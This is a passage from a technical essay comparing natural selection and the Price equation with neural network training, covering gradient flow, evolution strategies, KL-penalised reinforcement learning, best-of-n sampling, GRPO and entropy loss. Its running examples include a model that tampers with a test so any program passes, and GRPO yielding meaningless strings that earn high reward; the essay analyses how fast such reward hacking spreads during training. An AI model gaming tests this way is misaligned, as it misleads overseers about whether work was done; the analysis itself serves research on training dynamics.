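| Noise $\xi$ | Genetic drift | None, or sampling error if each step uses only some of the data | The same sampling error |

Adam illustrates the effect of the metric. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.01 and another a steady gradient of 1, plain gradient descent moves the second a hundred times as far as the first. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so it moves both weights by about the same amount.

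In a population, the metric is the existing variation. If every plant had 20 cm roots, selection could not deepen them, even if deeper roots would help a great deal. Selection also uses up this variation, whereas a programmer chooses the step size in gradient descent, and training does not use it up. The same force can therefore produce very different responses over time in selection and gradient descent.

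Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the population shrink around its average. The fitted slopes then become the ordinary gradient, but the variances shrink to zero, which would stop all movement, so he replaces them with another metric, such as the step size. He argues that the terms of the law are sufficient to calculate the update, so knowing the shares of the types as well would add nothing. That is correct for the movement of the weights, but without the shares we can't calculate any of the quantities that biologists derive from them, including the KL divergence of one generation from the last.

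### An identity that fits every change

The Price equation makes no predictions, because it holds for any change. It defines relative fitness as the ratio of a type's new share to its old one, so if a flood killed plants at random, the survivors would have had high fitness by definition. Likewise, if someone overwrote a network's weights with random numbers, one could classify the result as bias and noise.

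Frank accepts this, but argues that the notation is still useful. Any process has a starting state, a rule of change and a final state, and someone who knows two of these can work out the third. The Price equation is used to work out the rule from the two states. This is like a biologist who observes a population change and tries to infer the cause, whereas a training program starts with the weights and the rule and calculates the next weights. Frank thinks that writing all these cases in one notation makes algorithms easier to compare and design. He also thinks it explains why quantities such as KL divergence appear in so many fields, since they follow from the definitions alone.

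If KL divergence appears wherever anyone tracks changing proportions, then finding it in both genetics and machine learning is not evidence that the two share a mechanism.

We can predict a change when we can specify the force and the metric in advance. In gradient descent the programmer can do this, because the loss function and the optimiser determine both. The predictions then come mostly from calculus rather than from the Price equation. Still, separating a change into parts can prevent mistakes. For example, many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay belongs to the bias term, and it brings weights that barely affect performance close to zero. Someone who attributed every change in a model to what its training rewarded would misunderstand why those weights are small.

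### How a property that nobody scored changes

A version of the Price equation for neural networks makes a more specific claim. It applies to gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights change at the rate $\nabla U$, the gradient of performance $U$. Let $x$ be any property that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the probability that a model admits a mistake in a particular conversation. By the chain rule,

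$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\nabla x\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\nabla x\cdot\nabla U.$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. This sum gives the rate at which the property changes, whether or not anyone scored that property.

Suppose a network has two weights. Performance rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and falls by 1 per unit of the second, so training raises the first and lowers the second. If $x$ rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 3 per unit of the second, the overlap is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so $x$ falls, although nobody penalised it. If $x$ rose by 2 per unit of the second weight instead of 3, the overlap would be zero and $x$ would not change for the moment.

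Geneticists use an almost identical formula for how selection on one trait changes another. The genetic formula places the variances and covariances of the genes between the two gradients, whereas plain gradient descent treats all weights alike. If both quantities are a network's outputs on different inputs, the dot product of their gradients is an entry in the neural tangent kernel, the matrix that describes how much a training step on one input changes the output on another.

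The formula assumes an exact gradient and vanishingly small steps, and it gives only the current rate of change. Both gradients change as the weights move, so an overlap measured early in training may be a poor predictor of the property's final value.

Even where the formula holds exactly, a behaviour need not spread the way an allele does. Suppose a single weight sets the probability $p$ of an action through the logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for turning a number into a probability. The action earns a reward of 1 and the alternative earns 0, so the average reward is $p$. The slope of the logistic curve is $p(1-p)$, and the overlap of $p$ with itself is the square of that slope:

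$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2.$$

An allele with a constant advantage spreads in proportion to $p(1-p)$, without the square. The difference matters most when $p$ is small, so training of this kind is much worse than natural selection at picking up something rare. An allele that starts at 0.1% takes 1.5 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. For the action, the ratio is more than nine.

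### Mutation and selection that follow the gradient

The AI safety researcher Oly Sourbut has proved that natural selection follows a gradient in three simplified models.

In the simplest case, a parent produces an exact clone and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The mutation changes all the genome's numbers at random and is equally likely to point in any direction. The mutant's chance of winning depends only on how much its fitness exceeds or falls short of the clone's, and fitter mutants win more often. For a very small mutation, that difference in fitness depends on how closely the mutation lines up with the fitness gradient. For example, a mutation straight uphill might win 51% of the time and its exact opposite 49%. Each winning mutation points in a nearly random direction, but over many wins the sideways parts cancel and a small uphill movement remains.

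Sourbut's second model has a whole population, with mutations so rare that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The proof is the same, except that the chance of taking over replaces the chance of winning. The third model allows many mutations to spread at once. It assumes recombination, so that each mutation spreads or declines according to its own effect on fitness, and a fitness function that does not depend on which other organisms are in the population. Sourbut says that none of these assumptions is wholly true of real organisms.

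The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to calling this an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from estimating the gradient on a small sample of the data, a mini-batch, so its structure depends on the data. Suppose that two weights have no effect on the loss on average, but that each training example pushes both of them by the same random amount, up for some examples and down for others. The average push over a mini-batch is then also the same for both weights, so they wander together and the difference between them never changes. In Sourbut's model, a mutation that raises one weight and lowers the other is as likely as one that raises both, and selection favors neither, so the two weights wander independently.

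nostalgebraist also pointed out that plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a constant learning rate, whereas in Sourbut's model the multiplier can itself depend on how steep the gradient is. And the proof needs infinitely small mutations, while gradient descent is useful largely because it works with big steps. With big steps the methods come apart, because trying out a mutation reveals how the landscape curves and a gradient doesn't. More generally, nostalgebraist found the result unsurprising. If mutations have no preferred direction, the gradient is the only thing that could supply one. By that standard almost every optimiser that doesn't calculate curvature is equivalent to gradient descent, even though engineers keep inventing new ones because the differences matter.

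Sourbut replied that a richer model could include varying environments, which would serve as the data and correlate changes in different genes. This works if many mutations experience the same conditions, such as one dry season, because they then share the same selection pressure. If each mutation experiences its own random conditions, the pressures average out and the correlation disappears. On step size, he answered that momentum and Adam also alter the steps, and that people still treat them as members of the same family. He conceded that he had not shown the noise to be equivalent. His later position is that the models belong to the broad class of stochastic gradient methods, and that calling them "SGD" without qualification might mislead.

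Selection can reproduce gradient descent's constant learning rate, but only under some rules for accepting mutations. An earlier paper, *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020), analysed a procedure that adds a random number of typical size $\sigma$ to every weight of a network. The procedure always keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by $\Delta L$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the selection is. For small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent with a constant learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus noise. If the procedure instead rejects every change that raises the loss, the average step has a fixed length of about $0.4\sigma$, however steep the slope. The noise is equally strong in all directions and independent between weights, so nostalgebraist's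 example of the two weights still holds.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 90 weights that learned to reproduce a sine wave. They compared one run of gradient descent with 1,000 runs of mutation and selection under the strict rule, all from the same starting weights. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and their average followed it closely, though the largest weights differed somewhat. For a network with 7,489 parameters and eight hidden layers, the average of 100 runs was nearly the same as the network produced by gradient descent. In another test with a more lenient rule, single runs looked almost nothing like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 still approximated it.

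Under the strict rule, the formulas also imply that the ratio of random movement to movement along the gradient grows with the square root of the number of weights, reaching about 150 for a typical step in the larger network. A lineage can still make progress, just as steady selection can outpace drift over many generations.

### What the population could be

Whitelam and colleagues stress that their procedure needs no population, only a single network and a rule for accepting changes. Ordinary gradient descent also has no population, and it accepts every change. To apply biologists' population measures to it, researchers would first have to define what counts as the population.

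One answer is to imagine a cloud of networks around the current one. Suppose the cloud is Gaussian, with variance $\eta$ in every direction, and a network with performance $U$ has fitness $e^{U}$. If $U$ is nearly linear across the cloud, one generation of selection moves the centre by $\eta\nabla U$ and leaves the shape unchanged. This is a gradient step with step size $\eta$, and the new cloud's KL divergence from the old one is $\tfrac12\eta\lvert\nabla U\rvert^2$ nats.

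But other clouds give the same step. If the variance is four times as large and the fitness is $e^{U/4}$, the centre moves just as far, but the divergence is a quarter as large. Neither cloud exists, so nothing about the training run shows which one is right. Any number of bits calculated this way therefore depends as much on the assumed width of the cloud as on the training.

The idea has some basis, since networks close to a trained one do vary in useful ways. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes specialists in many different tasks as dense around the weights of a pretrained model. It suggests that pretraining leaves a broad region of good weights, and that only a few directions within it matter for any particular task. Frank suggests how training could produce a real cloud. When noise dominates the gradient, a single run visits many sets of weights around its path, and these can serve as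 a population spread over time. But the mini-batch noise then determines the cloud's shape. With nostalgebraist's two weights, the cloud would be a line, with no variation in the difference between them.

Another candidate is the set of circuits inside the network, meaning groups of weights that together perform some function. This is the kind of competition that Ding and colleagues had in mind when they described possible solutions fighting for limited resources. In simple cases the arithmetic does resemble selection. Suppose a circuit's contribution to the output is $c=ab$, where the weight $a$ detects a pattern and the weight $b$ passes it on. Gradient descent raises $a$ at a rate proportional to $b$, and $b$ at a rate proportional to $a$. If the two start out equal,

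$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2cg,$$

where $g$ is how much performance would improve per unit of extra contribution. The circuit grows in proportion to its current strength, just as a type with more members has more offspring.

Suppose two such circuits are equally good at a task that requires a total contribution of 1, and they start at 0.001 and 0.003. Both grow by the same factor until they reach 0.25 and 0.75, when $g$ falls to zero and growth stops. The limited resource is the remaining error, and the circuit with the head start corrects most of it. However, the weaker circuit survives indefinitely, whereas drift in a finite population would eventually eliminate one of two equally fit types. The resemblance also depends on how the network is built. If a contribution depended on one weight instead of a product of two, it would grow at the same rate whatever its current strength. Real circuits also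 share weights, so it may be unclear how many there are or which weights belong to each.

The remaining possibility is that a single network contains no population. The gradient-overlap formula would still hold, since it doesn't depend on one, but effective population size and a type's share would have no meaning for the weights. A type's share would still have meaning for a language model's outputs, because the model assigns each possible output a probability.

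### Experiments with real populations of networks

Evolution strategies avoid the problem by creating a population. In each generation, the program makes $N$ copies of a network, adds a different random perturbation $\varepsilon_i$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then updates the original:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

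Here $Z_i$ is the score of copy $i$, rescaled so that each generation's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sum divided by $N$ is the covariance between score and perturbation, so the method estimates the first term of the Price equation directly. Unlike organisms, the copies have no descendants of their own, because the program blends them into one network and builds the next generation around it.

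If the perturbations are tiny, this method just estimates the gradient. If they are larger, it maximises the average score of the whole cloud, which can be a different goal from maximising the score at its centre. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines this difference on test landscapes, including a hill whose summit has a small hole where the score is zero. A narrow cloud stops at the edge of the hole, as gradient ascent does, but a wide cloud settles with its centre in the hole because most of its members are then on the high ground around it.

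They found a related effect in a simulated humanoid robot that learns to walk, controlled by a network with about 167,000 weights. They trained ten networks with evolution strategies and others with a genetic algorithm or TRPO, a policy-gradient method (one that makes sampled actions more likely when they score well). All reached about the same score. They then perturbed each network 1,000 times and measured how much of its score it kept. The networks trained with evolution strategies were significantly more robust than the others. Robustness was not part of the score, but a wide cloud of perturbed networks selects for it because fragile neighbours lower the average score.

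Selection alone does not explain this result, because the genetic algorithm also selected among mutants, keeping the top 5% of a population of about 12,500, and its networks were the least robust of all. The algorithm could only learn with mutations about a ninth as large, so its networks were under much less pressure to tolerate big changes. Biologists call a similar effect in organisms with high mutation rates "survival of the flattest". Grimmer describes work by Kucharavy and colleagues that draws the same parallel with stochastic gradient descent, which can favour broad, flat regions of the loss.

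In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of large language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most researchers had assumed this would not work, because random perturbations would almost never point in a useful direction. The population was only 30, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks a thousandth of the size. On Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, the method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, raised it to 32.5% with the same number of evaluations.

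Such a large advantage may be specific to those models and settings. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 generations of evolution strategies, and to 74.5% with GRPO. The two methods also produced broadly similar results on mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension.

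After training on Countdown, the model trained with evolution strategies ended up 87 times as far from its starting weights as the model trained with GRPO, in an almost perpendicular direction. Yet when Hoy and colleagues blended the two models' final weights in various proportions, the blends performed about as well as the originals or better. Apparently, both models had stayed within one broad region of weights that perform well, and most of the distance covered by evolution strategies was irrelevant to the task.

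The explanation is a form of drift. In directions that don't affect the score, each generation adds a random step, so after $T$ generations the expected squared distance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2Td}{N},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. With a step size of 0.00075, 100 generations, 4 billion weights and a population of 30, this gives a distance of about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. As in genetics, the variance due to chance is inversely proportional to the size of the population. The match is so close because nearly all directions are neutral. In this experiment selection and drift are both present, in known amounts, and drift accounts for nearly all the movement.

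*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) puts the ratio at 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for every unit of improvement. According to its analysis, training still works because irrelevant movement does little harm if it is small enough that the landscape's curvature has little effect. *Hyper-ES* (2026) uses much the same geometry to argue that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable in large language models, and that the search should be confined to a few directions relevant to the task. The results of Qiu and colleagues and of Hoy and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the claim that these strategies are ineffective, but instability is a real risk.

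The effect of population size varies with the model and the type of score. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training on school mathematics problems when the population was 8 or 16, and kept improving when it was 32 or 64. For models three and six times as large, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave much closer results. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a small population may contain no differences in score to select on. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces another failure to the rescaling of scores. With two copies, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, so a trivial difference moves the weights as far as a huge one. In a biological population, a tiny advantage changes each variant's share only slightly.

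Drift in the weights can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. Hoy and colleagues trained models on the four tasks in turn and measured how far each stage shifted their outputs on the others. Training on mathematics shifted the outputs on chemistry questions by a median of 0.31 nats with evolution strategies and 0.01 nats with GRPO. Over all stages, the average shift on other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task with evolution strategies and 23% with GRPO, though there were only three runs and these figures varied greatly among them. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO, but evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports considerable forgetting in smaller models.

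Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. When the penalty for departing from the original model was weak or absent, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earn a high reward. Evolution strategies never did this, even without such a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models with parameters close to those of a cheating model usually earn low rewards, so a method that scores many nearby models together avoids it. The same mechanism made the walking robots robust, but Qiu and colleagues have no direct evidence for it in language models.

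There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) found that as the number of weights grows, evolution strategies behave more and more as if the landscape were linear. On a linear landscape, the average score of a cloud equals the score at its centre, so a wide cloud would select only for what the gradient already selects for.

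## Reinforcement learning as selection among sampled outputs

### A population for every prompt

Suppose a developer gives a language model the same faulty program 1,000 times. The model repairs the program in 200 of the outputs, alters the test so that any program would pass in 10, and fails in the rest. The model's possible outputs for this prompt form the kind of population that the biologists' measures require. Each output's share of the population is the probability that the model produces it, and the 1,000 outputs are a finite sample from that population. Every prompt has its own population.

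Developers already estimate the KL divergence of such a population from its original version by sampling outputs from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each output's probability. According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, they watch this number during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

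### Reward with a KL penalty

When developers penalise a model for drifting from its original version, training aims to maximise

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities of output $y$ under the original and the trained model, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The number $\beta$ is the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence.

To find the best possible $q$, define $w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and let $\bar w=\sum_y p(y)w(y)$ be its average over the original model's outputs. Substituting $r=\beta\ln w$ and rearranging gives

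$$J(q)=\beta\ln\bar w-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,q^*),\qquad q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\bar w}.$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The divergence in the second is zero when $q=q^*$ and positive otherwise, so $q^*$ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes essentially the same proof. The result is the formula for one generation of selection:

| Selection | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
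|---|---|
| Old share $p_i$ | Probability $p(y)$ under the original model |
| Fitness $w_i$ | $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ |
| Average fitness $\bar w$ | Average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the original model's outputs |
| New share $q_i$ | Optimal probability $q^*(y)$ |

Reward is therefore log fitness multiplied by $\beta$. If 20% of a model's outputs earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, a $\beta$ of 0.91 gives the successful outputs a fitness of 3. Their optimal share is then 43%, as it was for the deep-rooted plants. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, their fitness is about 22,000 and their optimal share is 99.98%.

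One can also read $1/\beta$ as a number of generations. Ten generations of selection with fitness $e^{r}$ multiply each output's share by $e^{10r}$ before normalising, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 does the same in one step. Training without a penalty corresponds to unlimited generations, which leave only the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

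They themselves interpret the formula as Bayesian. The original model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. For example, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta=1$. The optimum is then the distribution produced by sampling texts from the original model and keeping each one with that probability.

Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian account had not explained why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for weak selection suggests a reason. When $\beta$ is large, the optimum raises average reward by about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$ and has a divergence of about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta^2$, so the gain in reward is

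$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,D}.$$

If rewards follow a bell curve across outputs, this holds for strong selection too. The explanation assumes that training passes close to the optimum for one $\beta$ after another, which isn't true of every training rule.

Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert's examples include the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Without the penalty, the formula doesn't predict where training will end, but training doesn't necessarily collapse quickly. In one such run, on a 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples.

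The first project to train language models on human feedback instead set a target for the divergence, in effect choosing in advance how many nats of selection to apply. A controller adjusted $\beta$ to reach the target, so that runs with different random seeds ended up equally far from the original model.

### Picking the best of several outputs

A developer can also select without training at all, by sampling $n$ outputs, keeping the one with the highest score and discarding the rest. To calculate the information gained, rank all possible outputs by score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection has changed the share of outputs at that rank. The divergence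 is therefore

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ this is about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. Selection that kept only the top sixteenth of all outputs would gain 4 bits, but the best of 16 samples falls in the top sixteenth only 64% of the time. The gain grows slowly with the number of samples, reaching 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers have treated as exact, is only an upper limit. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good output certain, which gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer takes. The formula is accurate if every output has a different score and the same output hardly ever comes up twice.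 For $n=16$, the error is then less than 0.0005 nats if no output has a probability above one in a million.

Pass/fail tests break the first of these conditions because all the passing outputs tie. If a fraction $p$ of outputs pass, picking a passing one can gain at most $-\ln p$ nats, so selection can add little on a problem that the model usually solves. Haldane found the same quantity for an allele that starts at frequency $p$ and spreads through the whole population.

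### Why rare behaviours rise slowly

Training usually moves a model by many small steps, and whether these resemble selection depends on the rule for each step. In continuous time, selection follows the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Here the reward $r_i$ plays the part of a growth rate. A language model doesn't store probabilities directly. It computes a number called a logit for each option, then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, an operation called softmax. In the simplest case, every output has a logit $z_i$ of its own. The replicator equation then amounts to changing each logit at the rate $r_i-\bar r$. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the ordinary policy gradient changes it at the rate

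$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The extra factor $p_i$ makes the ordinary gradient small for rare outputs. A variant, the natural policy gradient, removes this factor by measuring step size as the change in output probabilities instead of logits. In this simple case it gives the replicator equation exactly. If the rewards stay fixed, then by time $t$ it has multiplied each share by $e^{r_it}$ before normalising, which gives the KL-penalised optimum for $\beta=1/t$. But developers rarely use it on large language models, because the calculation takes too long.

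Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, so that only tampering with the test earns a reward of 1, and the model does this 1% of the time. Everything else counts as one behaviour with a reward of 0. Under the replicator equation, tampering initially grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Under the ordinary gradient, the logit for tampering rises at 0.0099 and the other falls at the same rate, and the share grows at

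$$2p^2(1-p)^2\approx0.0002,$$

about a fiftieth of the replicator's rate. This is the squared growth law of the earlier example with a single weight, doubled because two logits now move. The gap widens as the starting share gets smaller:

| Starting share | Time to reach 50%, replicator equation | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
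| One in a million | 13.8 | 500,000 |

A developer could speed up either rule by choosing a larger step size, so the relevant comparison is down each column. The time grows with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity under selection, but in proportion to the rarity under the ordinary gradient.

Selection theory would therefore predict that a rare behaviour becomes common much earlier than it does. The slow start could also give false reassurance, because a behaviour that begins at a share of 0.1% stays below 1% for about nine tenths of the time it takes to reach 50%, then makes the rest of the rise in the last tenth.

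Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a game of matching pennies. The learner wins a round if it picks the same side of the coin as its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees what every choice would have earned, so luck in sampling doesn't affect the result. By the time the opponent switches, a learner that uses the ordinary gradient has made tails so improbable that it recovers slowly. If the learner can also forfeit, a useless third option, its shortfall against the best fixed choice grows in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stays nearly constant for a learner that uses a discrete version of the replicator equation.

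If a program learns only from sampled outputs, a behaviour with a probability of 1% appears about once in a hundred samples, and to compensate, the program would have to multiply its effect by 100 whenever it appeared. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, explain that this factor cancels out of the ordinary gradient but not out of the corrected, replicator version, whose updates are noisier as a result.

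### Scoring each output against its group

In a population, a type gains share only if its fitness is above average. GRPO builds this comparison into the score. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives each an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

If one output in a group of eight passes the test, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If seven pass, each gets only 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all fail, their rewards are equal, so there is no selection among them, and developers often skip the prompt. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes its use of GRPO in explicitly evolutionary terms. It selects for agreement with the majority's answer and maintains variation with a bonus for unusual reasoning.

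The advantage differs from relative fitness in its denominator. Relative fitness is fitness divided by the population average, so selection weakens as a population becomes more alike. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages have a variance of 1 however much the rewards differed. If an output's log fitness were its advantage times a small step size $\eta$, the gain from one round would be about $\eta^2/2$ nats on every prompt where the rewards differ. In this sense, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 would produce as much selection pressure as rewards of 0 and 1.

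Dividing by the standard deviation also speeds the growth of rare successes. When a fraction $p$ of outputs pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its analysis of GRPO. When 1% pass, this is about 0.1, so with very large groups, tampering would grow at about 0.002 instead of 0.0002, still only a fifth of the replicator's rate. With groups of eight, the increase is closer to threefold, and 92% of the groups contain no tampering.

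### The loss of variety

Selection uses up variation, and in language models the usual measure of what remains is entropy, the average of $-\ln p_i$ over the model's own outputs. It is zero if the model always gives the same output. Treating $-\ln p_i$ as a trait in the Price equation gives an exact formula for how one round of selection changes it:

$$\Delta H=-\operatorname{Cov}(w,\ln p)-D(q\,\|\,p).$$

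The covariance measures whether the outputs that gain share were already common. The second term, the KL gain, is negligible when selection is weak. A model that gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The entropy falls to 0.35 nats if A has twice the fitness of B and rises to 0.64 nats if B has twice the fitness of A.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the version for weak selection in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Each step of the natural policy gradient changes the entropy by about $-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p,A)$. For the ordinary policy gradient, $pA$ replaces $A$. In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because outputs with high rewards tended to be already probable under the model.

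Cui and colleagues trained 11 models on mathematics and programming for 2,400 steps. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 steps. Performance ($R$) followed a simple function of entropy ($H$), $R=-ae^{H}+b$, so they could estimate the ceiling that a model would reach when its entropy ran out. The pattern resembles a breeding programme that responds quickly to strong selection and then stalls. A few tokens accounted for much of the entropy loss. When they restrained the updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which were 0.02% of all tokens for the largest model, that model's average score rose from 45.8% to 52.2%.

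Later work supports the covariance as an explanation of the general trend but not as a precise forecast. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared the covariance with the actual change in entropy throughout training and found only weak correlations. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and developers normally use a form of Adam. The exact formula avoids this problem because it uses each output's actual growth, whatever caused it, while the forecast assumes that outputs grow in line with their scores.

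Jin and colleagues also showed that a model can improve without losing variety. When they kept entropy near its original level, accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended slightly above that of an unrestrained model. They traced the loss of entropy mainly to updates that reinforce successful outputs. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more left an entropy of 0.015, while training only on those with advantages of zero or less left 0.88. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also concludes, from theory, that reinforcing a successful output lowers entropy if that output is already probable enough.

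High entropy can be a bad sign too. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examines runs in which entropy rose sharply just as reward collapsed. Holding back the updates that lower entropy made the collapse come sooner. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one of Cui and colleagues' two methods for preserving entropy. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, by which time its outputs had grown until they hit the length limit. Another method in the same comparison drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0%. The amount of variety is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability unless one also knows whether the outputs differ in ways that matter to the task.

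### Where the match ends

Sampled outputs do not reproduce. The program discards them after each update and samples the next batch from the changed weights. An output that was not sampled can still become more probable because it resembles one that was, whereas an allele lost from a population returns only through mutation or migration.

Under the replicator equation, an output gains share whenever it scores above average. The ordinary gradient can break this rule even when every output has a separate logit. Suppose two correct outputs have shares of 1% and 59% and earn a reward of 1, while a wrong one has the remaining 40% and earns 0. The common correct output's logit rises so much faster that the rare one loses share. In a real network all outputs also depend on the same weights. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the resulting growth rate for output $i$ as

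$$\frac{d\ln p_i}{dt}=\eta\sum_j A_j\,\langle g_i,g_j\rangle,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the output's log probability, the angle brackets denote the overlap of two gradients, and the sum runs over the sampled outputs. Suppose the model samples a correct solution with an advantage of +1 and a similar one containing a slip with an advantage of −1. If the correct solution's gradient has an overlap of 1 with itself and 1.5 with the other, its growth rate is proportional to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The correct solution becomes less probable even though it scored above average, and the probability goes to outputs that nobody sampled. Neither the replicator equation nor the reweighting formula allows this when reward sets fitness.

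The same overlaps connect different prompts, so training on one prompt can change the output probabilities on others, as if a birth on one island changed the proportions of types on every other island. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its entropy also fell on prompts from other fields, though more slowly. Its average score on programming problems rose from 3.6% to between 7.9% and 12.4%, depending on the number of updates per batch. One can still measure the KL divergence separately for each prompt, but the rewards on that prompt don't account for all of it.

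## How many bits training supplies and how many the weights absorb

### Three quantities that share a unit

A figure in bits for how much a model learned in training can measure three different things. It can measure the information in the training signal, meaning how much the data or rewards reveal about the behaviour the developers want. It can measure how far the output distribution moved, given by the KL divergence of the trained model's outputs from the original model's. Or it can measure the description length of the weight change, which is the size of the smallest file that would let someone with the original model rebuild the trained one.

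The amount of information in the training signal, the change in a model's outputs and the change in its weights can differ enormously. Suppose a model writes fluent English and French, and answers a certain kind of question in French one time in a thousand. Its developer wants all of these answers in one language, and is equally likely to choose either. One bit of signal is enough to specify French. The output distribution then shifts by about 10 bits on every such prompt (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), and almost every word of a typical answer changes. The weight change could still be tiny, because the model already has the French vocabulary and grammar, and training only has to alter whatever selects the language. If the developer wanted a language the model had never seen, the signal would have to convey thousands of words and rules, and the weight change would have to store them.

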